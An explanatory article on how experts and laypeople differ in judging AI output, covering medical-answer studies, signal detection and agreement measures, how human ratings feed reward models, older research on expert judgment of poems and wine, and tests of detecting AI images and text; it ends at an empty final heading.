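# When experts and laypeople disagree about the quality of AI output

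## What it means to judge AI output, and how judgments are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write stories and programs, draw pictures, and answer medical and legal questions, and people judge how good the results are. Experts and laypeople often judge the same work differently. An expert here is someone with formal training or professional practice in the field of the work, and a layperson is someone without training in that field, however well educated otherwise. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have compared the two groups many times, partly to learn how far the public can trust what it reads, and partly because AI developers use human judgments to train and test their models.

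### Three tasks under one name

Hannover Medical School in Germany runs a drug information centre, where physicians and pharmacists answer other doctors' questions about medication. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared the centre's answers to 70 queries from 2023 with those of ChatGPT 3.5, a chatbot long since superseded. One chatbot answer described tazobactam as a sedative and warned of a possible interaction with hydromorphone, a strong opioid painkiller. Tazobactam is not a sedative. Doctors give it with an antibiotic to stop bacteria from breaking the antibiotic down, and combining it with hydromorphone is usually unproblematic. The warning sounds sensible because two sedating drugs together can be dangerous, but a doctor who believed it might have held back a treatment the patient needed.

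There are three quite different things to ask a reader about that answer. Did a person or an AI write it? (Source identification.) Is it better than the physician's answer? (A preference judgment, for which no answer key exists.) Is it right about tazobactam? (A correctness judgment, which anyone can check in a pharmacology reference without consulting the reader at all.)

Three physicians did all three tasks on the 70 pairs, without labels to show which answer was which. They were a resident with one year of experience, a resident with four, and a clinical pharmacologist with 23. They picked out the chatbot's answers 98.6 to 100% of the time and preferred the centre's answers 97 to 100% of the time. On errors they came apart. The pharmacologist found false information in 39 of the chatbot's 70 answers, the first-year resident in 32 and the fourth-year resident in only 23. So near-unanimity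 about who wrote an answer, and about which answer was better, went along with wide disagreement about what was false. (The preferences deserve some caution. The evaluators were also authors of the study, and since they could nearly always spot the chatbot, the comparison was blind in name only.)

Laypeople can be unable to tell whether a doctor or an AI wrote a medical answer and still have firm opinions about whether the answer is valid. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions from a telemedicine site, generated answers with the older model GPT-3, and had four physicians grade the answers for accuracy. About 100 people recruited online tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 whether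 they were right or wrong. A second group, who did not know the sources, judged whether each answer was valid. They accepted 81% of the doctors' answers, 95% of the AI answers that the physicians had graded as accurate, and 87% of the AI answers that the physicians had graded as poor.

Laypeople can detect some errors in AI output. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice on complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. Depending on the item, 62% to 87% agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, while 11% to 36% said the same of the inaccurate advice. A third accepted a wrong answer about a headache with visual disturbance, which is worrying.

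Whether people can identify the source of a text does not determine how they judge its safety or quality. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians reading answers to radiation oncology questions correctly named the source for 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the clinicians'. A reviewer marked 16% of the model's answers and 13% of the clinicians' as potentially harmful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers correctly named the source of poems 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

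### Who counts as an expert, and who is the layperson

Studies use "expert" to mean at least four things: a credential, years of practice, specialization in the exact question, and experience with AI-written text. A person can have any one of these without the others.

Studies in radiology show that the first three don't always go together. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, non-physicians caught 38% of the mistakes in radiology reports, physicians from other specialties 66%, junior radiologists 80% and senior radiologists 78%. Physicians did much better than non-physicians, and radiologists did better still, but senior radiologists did about as well as junior ones. Radiologists can also differ in skill, so saying only that a radiologist checked a report leaves it unclear how reliable the check was. In *Large Language Model–Assisted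 Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists with differing experience correctly identified 67%, 53% and 45% of the same 335 confirmed errors, while the language model Qwen3 identified 96%.

Experience with AI text is a separate skill that matters mainly for source identification. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to say whether non-fiction articles were written by a person or an AI. The five who often used language models for writing correctly identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as AI. The other four identified 56.7% and mislabeled about 52%. The sample is very small, and the researchers recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer. Still, a majority vote of the five got only one of 300 articles wrong.

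In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people told AI answers from human ones well above chance, but those who reported more chatbot use did no better. This can be reconciled with the previous result if what matters is working closely on AI prose. Russell and colleagues placed freelancers in their weak group for reasons that included never using language models and using them only for tasks other than writing. Credentials help little. In one study reviewed by Ramos (2026) in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time.

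Some of the skill can be taught, at least for images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on the flaws of AI images. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%.

The laypeople are mostly people who sign up for paid tasks online. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing with 131 lay judges from the recruitment site Prolific, on the reasoning that expert writers do not always represent the people who buy books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used 516 college-educated general readers. Shekar and colleagues' participants were mainly between 18 and 49 and only imagined themselves as patients, so they may well have read differently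 from sick people reading about their own symptoms.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and leaning

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, but it doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes. For example, two hypothetical judges might each read 100 AI texts and 100 human texts. Judge A labels 90 of the AI texts as AI, but also 50 of the human ones. Judge B labels only 50 of the AI texts as AI, and 10 of the human ones. Both get 140 of 200 right, or 70%. A teacher who relied on Judge A would wrongly accuse half of the honest students. Relying on Judge B would reduce that to a tenth, but the teacher would miss half of the students who cheated.

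Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, separates the two things that accuracy mixes. It starts from the hit rate (the share of AI texts called AI) and the false-alarm rate (the share of human texts called AI). The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Then

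d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Sensitivity measures how well the judge tells AI texts from human ones, with 0 meaning no better than guessing. The response criterion, c, measures which answer the judge leans toward. When AI texts are the target to detect, a negative c means the judge leans toward answering "AI", and a positive c means the judge leans toward "human".

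Judges A and B have the same sensitivity but opposite criteria. In real data, judges with equal accuracy can also differ in sensitivity. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) gave five medical professionals 125 reports on spine scans, 104 by radiologists and 21 by ChatGPT-4o. A radiology resident and a general practitioner were both 65.6% accurate.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
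|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (invented) | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Judge B (invented) | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Resident, Zanardo and colleagues | 14% (3 of 21) | 24% (25 of 104) | 65.6% | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| General practitioner, same study | 81% (17 of 21) | 38% (39 of 104) | 65.6% | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The general practitioner could tell the AI reports from the human ones, but the resident could not. The resident's d′ was slightly negative, which is best read as zero because there were only 21 AI reports. Most of the reports were human, so a judge who answered "human" every time would have scored 83.2%, more than either of them or the orthopaedic surgeon (78.4%). Accuracy figures should therefore be reported with the proportions of human and AI items.

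Two people with the same d′ can also get different scores. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but both have a d′ of 2.0, because the second is much readier to say yes. For comparison, the averages in Russell and colleagues work out to a d′ of about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others, while the people in *Beyond pass or fail* reached 1.36 and 1.10 on its two tasks.

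Researchers usually report preference judgments as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons that one kind of work wins, because these judgments have no hits or false alarms. If judges choose the AI story in 60 of 100 pairs, its win rate is 60%, and 50% would be a tie. The win rate doesn't show how the choices divide among the judges. A 60% win rate could mean that every judge chose the AI story 60% of the time, or that 60% of the judges always chose it and the rest never did.

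### Agreement is not correctness

Since there is often no key, researchers lean heavily on whether judges agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a worked example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. Given how often each says "abnormal", they would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.69. Two people checking 100 chatbot answers could also agree on 85% of them if one flags 10 as wrong, the other flags 9, and only two answers appear on both lists. But because each says "fine" about nine times in ten, chance agreement is already about 83%, and kappa drops to 0.13.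 This matters for AI output because errors become rarer as models improve, so two people can agree that most answers are fine largely by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can be used with more than two judges. The Hannover physicians' alpha was 0.943 on which answer was better and 0.486 on whether an answer contained false information. Krichevsky and colleagues treat anything below 0.667 as insufficient. Agreement on false information was low partly because some evaluators marked an omission as an error and others apparently did not.

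Reliability means that judges agree with each other, or with themselves on another day. Validity means that their judgments measure what they are supposed to measure. If two laypeople both wrongly accept that tazobactam is a sedative, their judgments are reliable but not valid. Low reliability does limit validity, however, because judges who contradict each other about a fact cannot all be right.

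An answer key needs the same scrutiny, because people made it. Shekar and colleagues counted an AI answer as highly accurate if none of the four physicians said "no" and at most two said "maybe", so an answer that left half the panel unsure could pass. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the advice themselves, without having a clinician check the labels. The radiologists in Zanardo and colleagues scored the "accuracy" of each report's conclusions without seeing the scans, so they could judge whether the report was coherent but not whether the patient had a slipped disc.

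### How verdicts become training signals and scores

Developers collect verdicts like these in bulk. Ratings or choices used to train a model are called human feedback, and the standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. The developer then trains the first model further, using the reward model's scores in place of human judgments, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists other forms of feedback, including demonstrations, ratings and written critiques, but developers usually train reward models on comparisons.

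The link from choices to scores is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a useful approximation of human preferences. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The win rate depends only on the gap between scores. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, and a 90% win rate to about 2.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the result is a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measure. The formula does not include people's reasons for their choices.

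In an example with invented numbers, a developer shows the false tazobactam answer to 100 laypeople beside a short, correct one. Twenty notice the mistake and choose the correct answer. Of the 80 who miss it, 60 choose the false answer because it is longer and looks more thorough. The false answer therefore wins 60 to 40, its score ends up 0.4 above the correct answer's, and further training makes answers like it more common. Among 100 clinical pharmacologists, perhaps 10 would choose it, and its score would end up 2.2 below the correct answer's. If the developer pools the two groups equally, the false answer gets 35% of the choices and loses. With nine laypeople to every pharmacologist, it gets 55% and wins, even though each group's preferences are the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not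 recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on whom the developer sampled and how the method combines their choices.

A verdict can also serve as an evaluation label, which is used to measure a model rather than train it. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, turn these labels into scores. The score is usually the share of correct answers when there is an answer key, and often a win rate against another model or a person when there isn't. The choice of judge matters just as much here, because the same false answer would raise a model's score if the 100 laypeople judged it and lower it if the pharmacologists did.

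Researchers often use a rubric, a written list of separate criteria, to make scores depend less on overall impressions. The radiologist and residents in Zanardo and colleagues scored each report from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including the completeness of the findings and the clarity of the description of the imaging technique. All three rated the human reports higher on every criterion except imaging technique, where they saw no difference, and a single overall grade would not have shown that exception.

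Human judges are slow and cost money, so developers also use LLM judges, which are large language models that score the output of other models or their own. An LLM judge often follows a rubric or guide that people wrote, so it still relies on human judgment from an earlier stage. The measures above also apply to LLM judges. *Represented but misread* (2026) computes d′ and c for language models that classify German texts as human-written or AI-written, and tries to shift their leaning by swapping the order of the answer options or stating what share of the texts is AI-written.

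Russell and colleagues turned their best freelancers' explanations into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When the model answered directly, the guidebook raised its hit rate from 71% to 76% and its false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 8.7%. Its d′ works out to about 2.1 both with and without the guidebook, so the model had become more likely to say "AI" but no better at telling AI text from human text.

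## Why experts and laypeople might judge differently: theory and studies from before AI

Psychologists and economists were comparing how trained and untrained people judge poems, collages, wine and surgery decades before chatbots were widely used. Their results suggest three explanations for why the groups disagree: experts may perceive more than laypeople do, experts may apply different standards, or laypeople may mistake ease of reading for quality. More than one explanation can apply to the same work, but they lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them.

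### What each explanation predicts

If experts perceive more than laypeople, they should agree with one another, and independent evidence should confirm their judgments. A radiologist who sees a hairline fracture that a layperson misses can expect other radiologists to see it too, and a later scan to confirm it. Laypeople's judgments should resemble the experts' but contain more error. The experiment in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* found roughly this pattern. Experts working on a complex, loosely structured problem chose fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices did, and their judgments were more accurate and closer to one another. The researchers expected the gap between experts and novices to be widest on partly structured problems like this one, and smaller on very structured or very unstructured ones.

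If experts apply different standards from laypeople, they should also agree with one another, because they learned those standards from similar teachers and books. Agreement among experts therefore can't show whether they perceive more than laypeople or just want something different. When the two groups differ only in their standards, no outside check will settle who is right. For example, a poet may mark down a rhyme that a casual reader enjoys, though both hear it perfectly well.

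The last explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Short words, clear print, familiar phrases and a tidy layout all increase it. Ease feels pleasant, and people tend to attribute that feeling to the work, so an easy text seems better or truer than it is. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a more general habit called attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. For example, when people are told that a student called Julie read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her grade average at the end of college, most pick an average about as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only loosely related. Similarly, a reader who can't tell whether a medical answer is right may judge it by how well it reads.

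Kahneman and Klein think such shortcuts operate only where people lack real skill at the task. If so, polished writing should sway laypeople more than experts, and it should make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. That would explain why laypeople accept fluent errors in tests with a known answer. Confidence is a weak safeguard, because it often depends on how coherent the information is rather than how good it is. The clean way to test this is to write the same content in a smooth and a clumsy version and show both to experts and laypeople.

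### When expertise can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein began with opposing views of expert intuition, after years in which Kahneman documented the mistakes of confident professionals and Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly. They agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

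Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Experts on world politics don't meet the conditions, and in a 15-year study by Tetlock, their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

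Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that competence depends on the task and the field as well as the person. His review found good performance among livestock judges, grain inspectors, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and clinical psychologists. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

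A credential is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge a particular kind of AI output. A doctor may have had years of feedback on diagnoses but almost none on finding mistakes in other people's written answers. That might partly explain why the three physicians in Hannover disagreed so much about which chatbot answers contained false information. A fiction critic who praises a dull novel may hear from annoyed readers and see poor sales, but neither proves the verdict wrong. Critics may still know a great deal about novels, but nobody can verify their skill the way a blood test can verify a nurse's.

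### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Laypeople get feedback too, as customers, and economists classify goods by how much they get. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* lists four types. With ordinary goods, such as petrol, buyers already know what they are getting. They can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before paying, and they learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. The fourth type, credence goods, comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can't judge the quality of these goods even after using them.

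Car repair is the standard example. When the car runs again, the customer knows that the repair was enough. But *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) points out that the customer can't assess whether all of the work was necessary. Similarly, a patient whose cough clears up after a week of antibiotics doesn't know whether the antibiotics cured it. Legal advice may be even harder to judge, since a client whose contract is never disputed won't find out whether its clauses would have held up.

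With a short story, by contrast, the reader knows by the last page whether she enjoyed it, and no later discovery will show that she didn't. Most readers can't tell some things about a story, such as whether the writer copied it or got the history right, but a layperson's verdict is still good evidence about at least one thing that matters, her own enjoyment. Her verdict on a diagnosis is much weaker evidence about whether the diagnosis is right.

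Some evidence suggests that being able to judge a service affects what people receive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to undergo one of seven major operations. Surgeons may recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who can question them, but doctors and their families may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

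The economic theory is mostly about fraud, such as doctors charging for unnecessary operations. A chatbot doesn't earn such fees, but the gap in knowledge remains, and ordinary users who approve a wrong medical answer may never find out it was wrong.

### Poems, wine and theatre

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether students could replace poets as judges. The consensual assessment technique is a common way to measure creativity. Judges rate a set of works independently, with no rubric, using their own sense of what is creative. College students wrote 205 very short science-fiction poems, spending about ten minutes on each, and ten published poets and 106 other students rated them from 1 to 6.

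| | Poets | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 10 | 106 |
| Average rating | 3.09 | 4.47 |
| Reliability of the whole panel | 0.832 | 0.935 |
| Reliability adjusted to ten judges | 0.804 | 0.575 |

Reliability here is coefficient alpha, which runs up to 1 and estimates how consistent a panel's average ratings are. (It is not the same measure as Krippendorff's alpha.) It rises with the number of judges, because individual quirks cancel out. If r is the typical correlation between two judges, the reliability of k judges is

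k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The figures in the table imply an r of about 0.3 for the poets and 0.12 for the students. Two students picked at random agreed on very little, but the average of a hundred of them was extremely stable. (There were ten poets to begin with, so the adjustment should have left their figure unchanged. The drop is odd but too small to matter.)

The poets' and students' average ratings correlated at only 0.216, so they shared less than 5% of their variation. If the students had shared the poets' taste but rated less consistently, averaging so many of their ratings would have removed most of the noise and brought their ranking close to the poets'. Instead, the students had a shared taste of their own, so the perception explanation can't fully explain the disagreement, at least for these poems. Nobody measured whether the students preferred the poems that were easiest to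 read.

This matters for training models on ratings, since a statistical model of a judge also averages out noise. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Goldberg built a model of each of 29 clinicians to predict the clinician's diagnoses from patients' personality test results. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they didn't reproduce the clinicians' inconsistency. A reward model may similarly average out random disagreement among raters. But if the raters share a taste, as the students did, the model will learn that too.

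The poets were also harsher, giving scores 1.4 points lower on average. Harshness affects scores but not paired comparisons, because a judge who marks everything down by the same amount still picks the same winner.

The exact correlation calls for some caution. The students' highest average rating for any poem is listed as 6.88 on a scale that ends at 6, so there is some error in their data. Other comparisons also found closer agreement. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study by Amabile, who developed the technique, in which three groups rated collages by 22 girls. Artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with those of art teachers and 0.44 with those of psychologists. Agreement also seems to depend on what judges are asked to rate. When Hekkert and van Wieringen had experts and interested non-experts rate student art, the groups' scores were correlated for originality but not for craftsmanship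 or quality.

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, compared tasters' ratings with price. At 17 tastings, 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines that cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew which wine was which. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, coded as 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, which is a fairly low bar for counting as an expert.

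The researchers fitted a line relating ratings to the natural logarithm of price, with a slope of −0.048 for untrained tasters and about 0.09 for trained ones. A tenfold increase in price adds 2.3 to the logarithm, so it lowers the predicted rating by 0.11 for untrained tasters and raises it by 0.21 for trained ones. On a 100-point scale, that is about 4 points down and 7 points up. The evidence that the two groups differ is reasonably strong (p = 0.015). The evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker, reaching significance only at the 10% level. The effects are also tiny, since price and training together explain about half a percent of the variation in ratings.

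Untrained drinkers may fail to notice what is special about expensive wine, or they may notice and not care. Goldstein and colleagues discuss two experiments by Weil in which tasters received three glasses, two of them holding the same wine, and tried to pick the odd one out. The two wines differed about tenfold in price. Tasters succeeded 40% of the time in one experiment and 41% in the other, against 33% for guessing, so most of them couldn't perceive the difference. This is good evidence that laypeople and experts differ in perception. Those who picked correctly were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the expensive one. That is only weak evidence that their standards differ from experts', because with success rates this close to chance, roughly three quarters of the correct picks were probably lucky guesses, and lucky guessers would split evenly anyway. Goldstein and colleagues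 leave open whether trained tasters acquire their taste through training or take up training because they already had it.

Experts and crowds sometimes largely agree. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared how a panel of national experts and the backers on the largest crowdfunding site judged proposals for theatre projects. They chose theatre because they thought the two groups might differ greatly there, but the funding decisions showed significant agreement. When the groups disagreed, it was far more often because the crowd would fund a project that the experts might not. The outcomes of projects that only the crowd had backed did not differ, in quantity or quality, from those of projects that both groups had chosen.

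As with the poets, the experts were stricter, but this time their strictness brought no visible benefit. However, people who put their own money into a play are hardly typical laypeople. Many of them probably see a lot of theatre, and they were judging proposals, not performances. The result is better evidence about interested amateurs than about people recruited online to rate whatever they are shown.

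### Expert taste and convention

One objection to relying on experts in the arts is that their taste is partly convention. Poets learn to admire what other poets admire. This objection applies to the poetry study because Kaufman and colleagues recruited their ten poets through a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, and people with similar training might agree for that reason alone. Checking wine tasters' judgments against price has a similar problem. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux, so a trained taster who prefers expensive bottles may partly be agreeing with Parker.

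Convention probably isn't the whole explanation. Kaufman and colleagues point to earlier studies in which expert judges of art agreed even across different cultures, which is harder to attribute to one workshop or influential critic. They concede that agreement shows only that the experts share some standard, not that the standard is right.

The right standard depends partly on what the ratings are for. Kaufman and colleagues note that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales may do better to ask ordinary moviegoers than traditional experts, while asking the public to rate a new theory in nuclear engineering would make little sense. They also doubt that the most accomplished expert is always the best judge. Teachers who read beginners' poems every week might have judged these 205 poems better than published poets did, just as science teachers may judge a school science fair better than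 Nobel laureates would.

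## Tests of telling AI work from human work

Researchers can check whether a person or an AI made a picture, so differences in taste alone can't explain why one group gets it right more often than another. If training in a field makes people perceive more, experts should do better than laypeople on these tests. The results depend on the kind of work. Artists are clearly better than laypeople at spotting AI pictures, but lecturers, journal reviewers and coaches are often little better than chance at spotting AI text about their own subjects.

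### Artists and AI pictures

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to watercolour, and cropped out any signatures. Software wrote captions for some of the works, and five image generators turned the captions into 350 matching pictures. Three groups judged random sets of 20 images: 177 crowdworkers from Prolific, none of them full-time artists; 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media; and 13 high-profile artists whom the researchers knew to have experience identifying AI images.

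| Judges | Number | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 177 | 59.23% | 40.81% | 40.75% | 0.5 |
| Professional artists | 3,803 | 75.32% | 23.53% | 25.37% | 1.4 |
| Artists experienced with AI images | 13 | 83.00% | 20.78% | 14.63% | 1.9 |

A miss is an AI image that a judge called human, so the professionals' hit rate was 74.63%. Their d′ is z(74.63%) − z(23.53%) = 0.66 − (−0.72), or about 1.4. The crowdworkers did slightly better than chance, but they labeled about two in five human-made images as AI.

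The professionals mostly looked for inconsistencies, such as odd hands, hair or eyes, or armour that should have been symmetrical. They did best on cartoons (82% accuracy) and worst on oil and acrylic paintings (66%). The 13 experienced artists also drew on their knowledge of materials. For instance, they said the white quills over a dark area in one supposed watercolour were physically impossible, because watercolour is transparent. But their attention to detail also caused false alarms. In a human painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place, and the experts took this mistake for a sign of AI.

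Who took part probably explains some of the gap between the groups. Artists who answer a call for a study of AI images may well have looked at more of them than other artists have. They also spent longer on the pictures than the crowdworkers, who took part for the pay. The researchers picked the 13 experts for their experience, and the experts gave at most 260 verdicts in total. Ha and colleagues also left out every "not sure" answer, which raises the score of any group that used it for the hardest pictures. The generators date from late 2023 and early 2024, and even then some were much harder to detect than others. The professionals spotted 84% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL but only 62% of those from Midjourney 6.

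Artists have a smaller advantage when the clumsy AI pictures are removed. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports on a public quiz from 2024 in which 11,000 people classified 50 pictures. The blog's author chose prestigious human works and excluded AI pictures with garbled text, misshapen hands or an obvious house style. The average score was about 60%, almost the same as the crowdworkers' 59%, but professional artists scored only 66%, well below the 75% in Ha and colleagues. This is consistent with much of the artists' advantage coming from noticing blunders. Artists who also hated AI art did slightly better, at 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right, which luck can't plausibly explain.

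Most people in the quiz seem to have judged by style, despite a warning not to. If half the pictures in each category had been human, they would have called about 75% of those in 19th-century styles human, compared with 31% of the digital art. They mistook all the AI Impressionist pictures for human work and the only human one, a Gauguin, for AI.

### Professionals and AI text

Training in a field has helped much less with text. Ramos reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026, many of which tested professionals on the kind of document they handle at work.

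| Judges | Material | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | Excerpts resembling German theses | 63 | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 17 | 56% |
| Experienced coaches and recreational athletes | Half-marathon training plans | 6 | 67% |
| Security professionals | Phishing content | 21 | 57% |
| University English instructors | Translations into Arabic | 20 | 28% of machine translations |
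| Raters for a physical therapy programme | Personal statements | 2 | 97% and 99% |

The lecturers' figures work out to a d′ of about 0.5, the same as the crowdworkers' in the art study. Eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery also had trouble telling AI abstracts from human ones. The two physical therapy raters did much better, perhaps because they were unusually skilled or because the AI statements had an obvious giveaway.

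Ramos concludes that people in general don't reliably do better than chance. Only 2 of the review's 24 accuracy figures for text are clearly above 50%. That count is too pessimistic, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters and ignored how many texts each one judged. By that method, even a perfect score from two raters has a range that reaches down to about 34%, so the two physical therapy raters don't count as better than chance. They clearly did better than chance on the statements they judged, though two people are too few to show how other raters would do. The review also covers only the first 1,200 of more than 22,000 search results.

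One plausible reason training helped artists and not lecturers is that the image generators of 2024 made mistakes that art training teaches people to see, such as impossible brushwork. An economics lecturer knows when an argument about inflation is wrong, but that doesn't help much if the AI text gets inflation right and differs from a student's only in its phrasing.

### Experience, exposure and feedback

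Another possibility is that people learn to detect AI work by seeing a lot of it, whatever their field. The best support comes from the study by Russell and colleagues, in which people who often used language models for writing did very well. Of the four freelancers who did badly, one was a writer and another a copywriter and author, so a career in writing wasn't enough.

The strong group's high accuracy is partly a result of how the researchers selected its members, though. To find more people like their early top scorer, they recruited ten who edited or wrote professionally, often used language models and had edited AI text. They tested these recruits on five articles that at most two of the study's first five freelancers had classified correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those went on to classify at least 90% of a set of 60 articles correctly. The other six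 failed despite apparently ideal experience. The four who passed weren't just lucky, since guessing would almost never get 54 out of 60 right. But most of them had both a language profession and long practice with AI prose, so the study can't show which mattered more.

Studies that measure exposure on its own find a weak effect or none. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to classify portraits as real photographs or AI images. Accuracy correlated with self-reported exposure to AI at 0.25 among people on phones and 0.13 among people on computers. The larger correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy, and some of that may reflect age. Ramos includes a study of photorealistic images that tested 104 adults and found no significant difference by use of AI tools, work in the media or editing experience.

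How often someone uses AI predicts little about how well they can recognize its work, so the hypothesis that exposure matters more than training in the field is too simple. Practice with feedback, which Kahneman and Klein considered essential to reliable intuition, may help. An editor who works on both human and AI drafts, and knows which is which, can learn the differences, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes never has to tell its prose from a person's.

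Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether feedback helps people tell AI text from human text. Each of 254 Czech speakers judged 17 pairs of passages. The passages in a pair were each about 100 words long and continued the same original text, but a person had written one and GPT-4o the other. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they were right, while the rest got their results only at the end.

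The feedback group got 65.1% right and the other group 55.4%. (When people choose between two items side by side, d′ is √2 times the z-score of the proportion correct, so these figures correspond to d′ values of about 0.5 and 0.2.) The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group but did not rise in the other group. Self-reported frequency of AI use made no detectable difference in either group.

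Feedback seems to have helped partly by correcting a false belief that easy reading is a sign of a human author. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the passage participants rated easier to read was the human one. With feedback, the ratio fell to about 3.4. This is a form of the fluency effect in which ease of reading misled people about the source. People without feedback were also right less than half the time on the answers they felt surest of, a problem that feedback largely corrected. A teacher with the same misplaced confidence could easily accuse an innocent student.

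Lessons can also help with pictures. In an experiment on synthetic faces reported in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), some people studied typical flaws, some saw how the software produces a face, and some did both. All three groups became more accurate and more confident than people without training. But lessons about flaws may make people more likely to answer "AI" without making them better at telling the difference. Kamali and colleagues note that earlier visual training had helped people catch deepfakes but not recognize real images. Their own lesson for intelligence analysts used 50 AI images and only seven real ones.

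### How detection has held up

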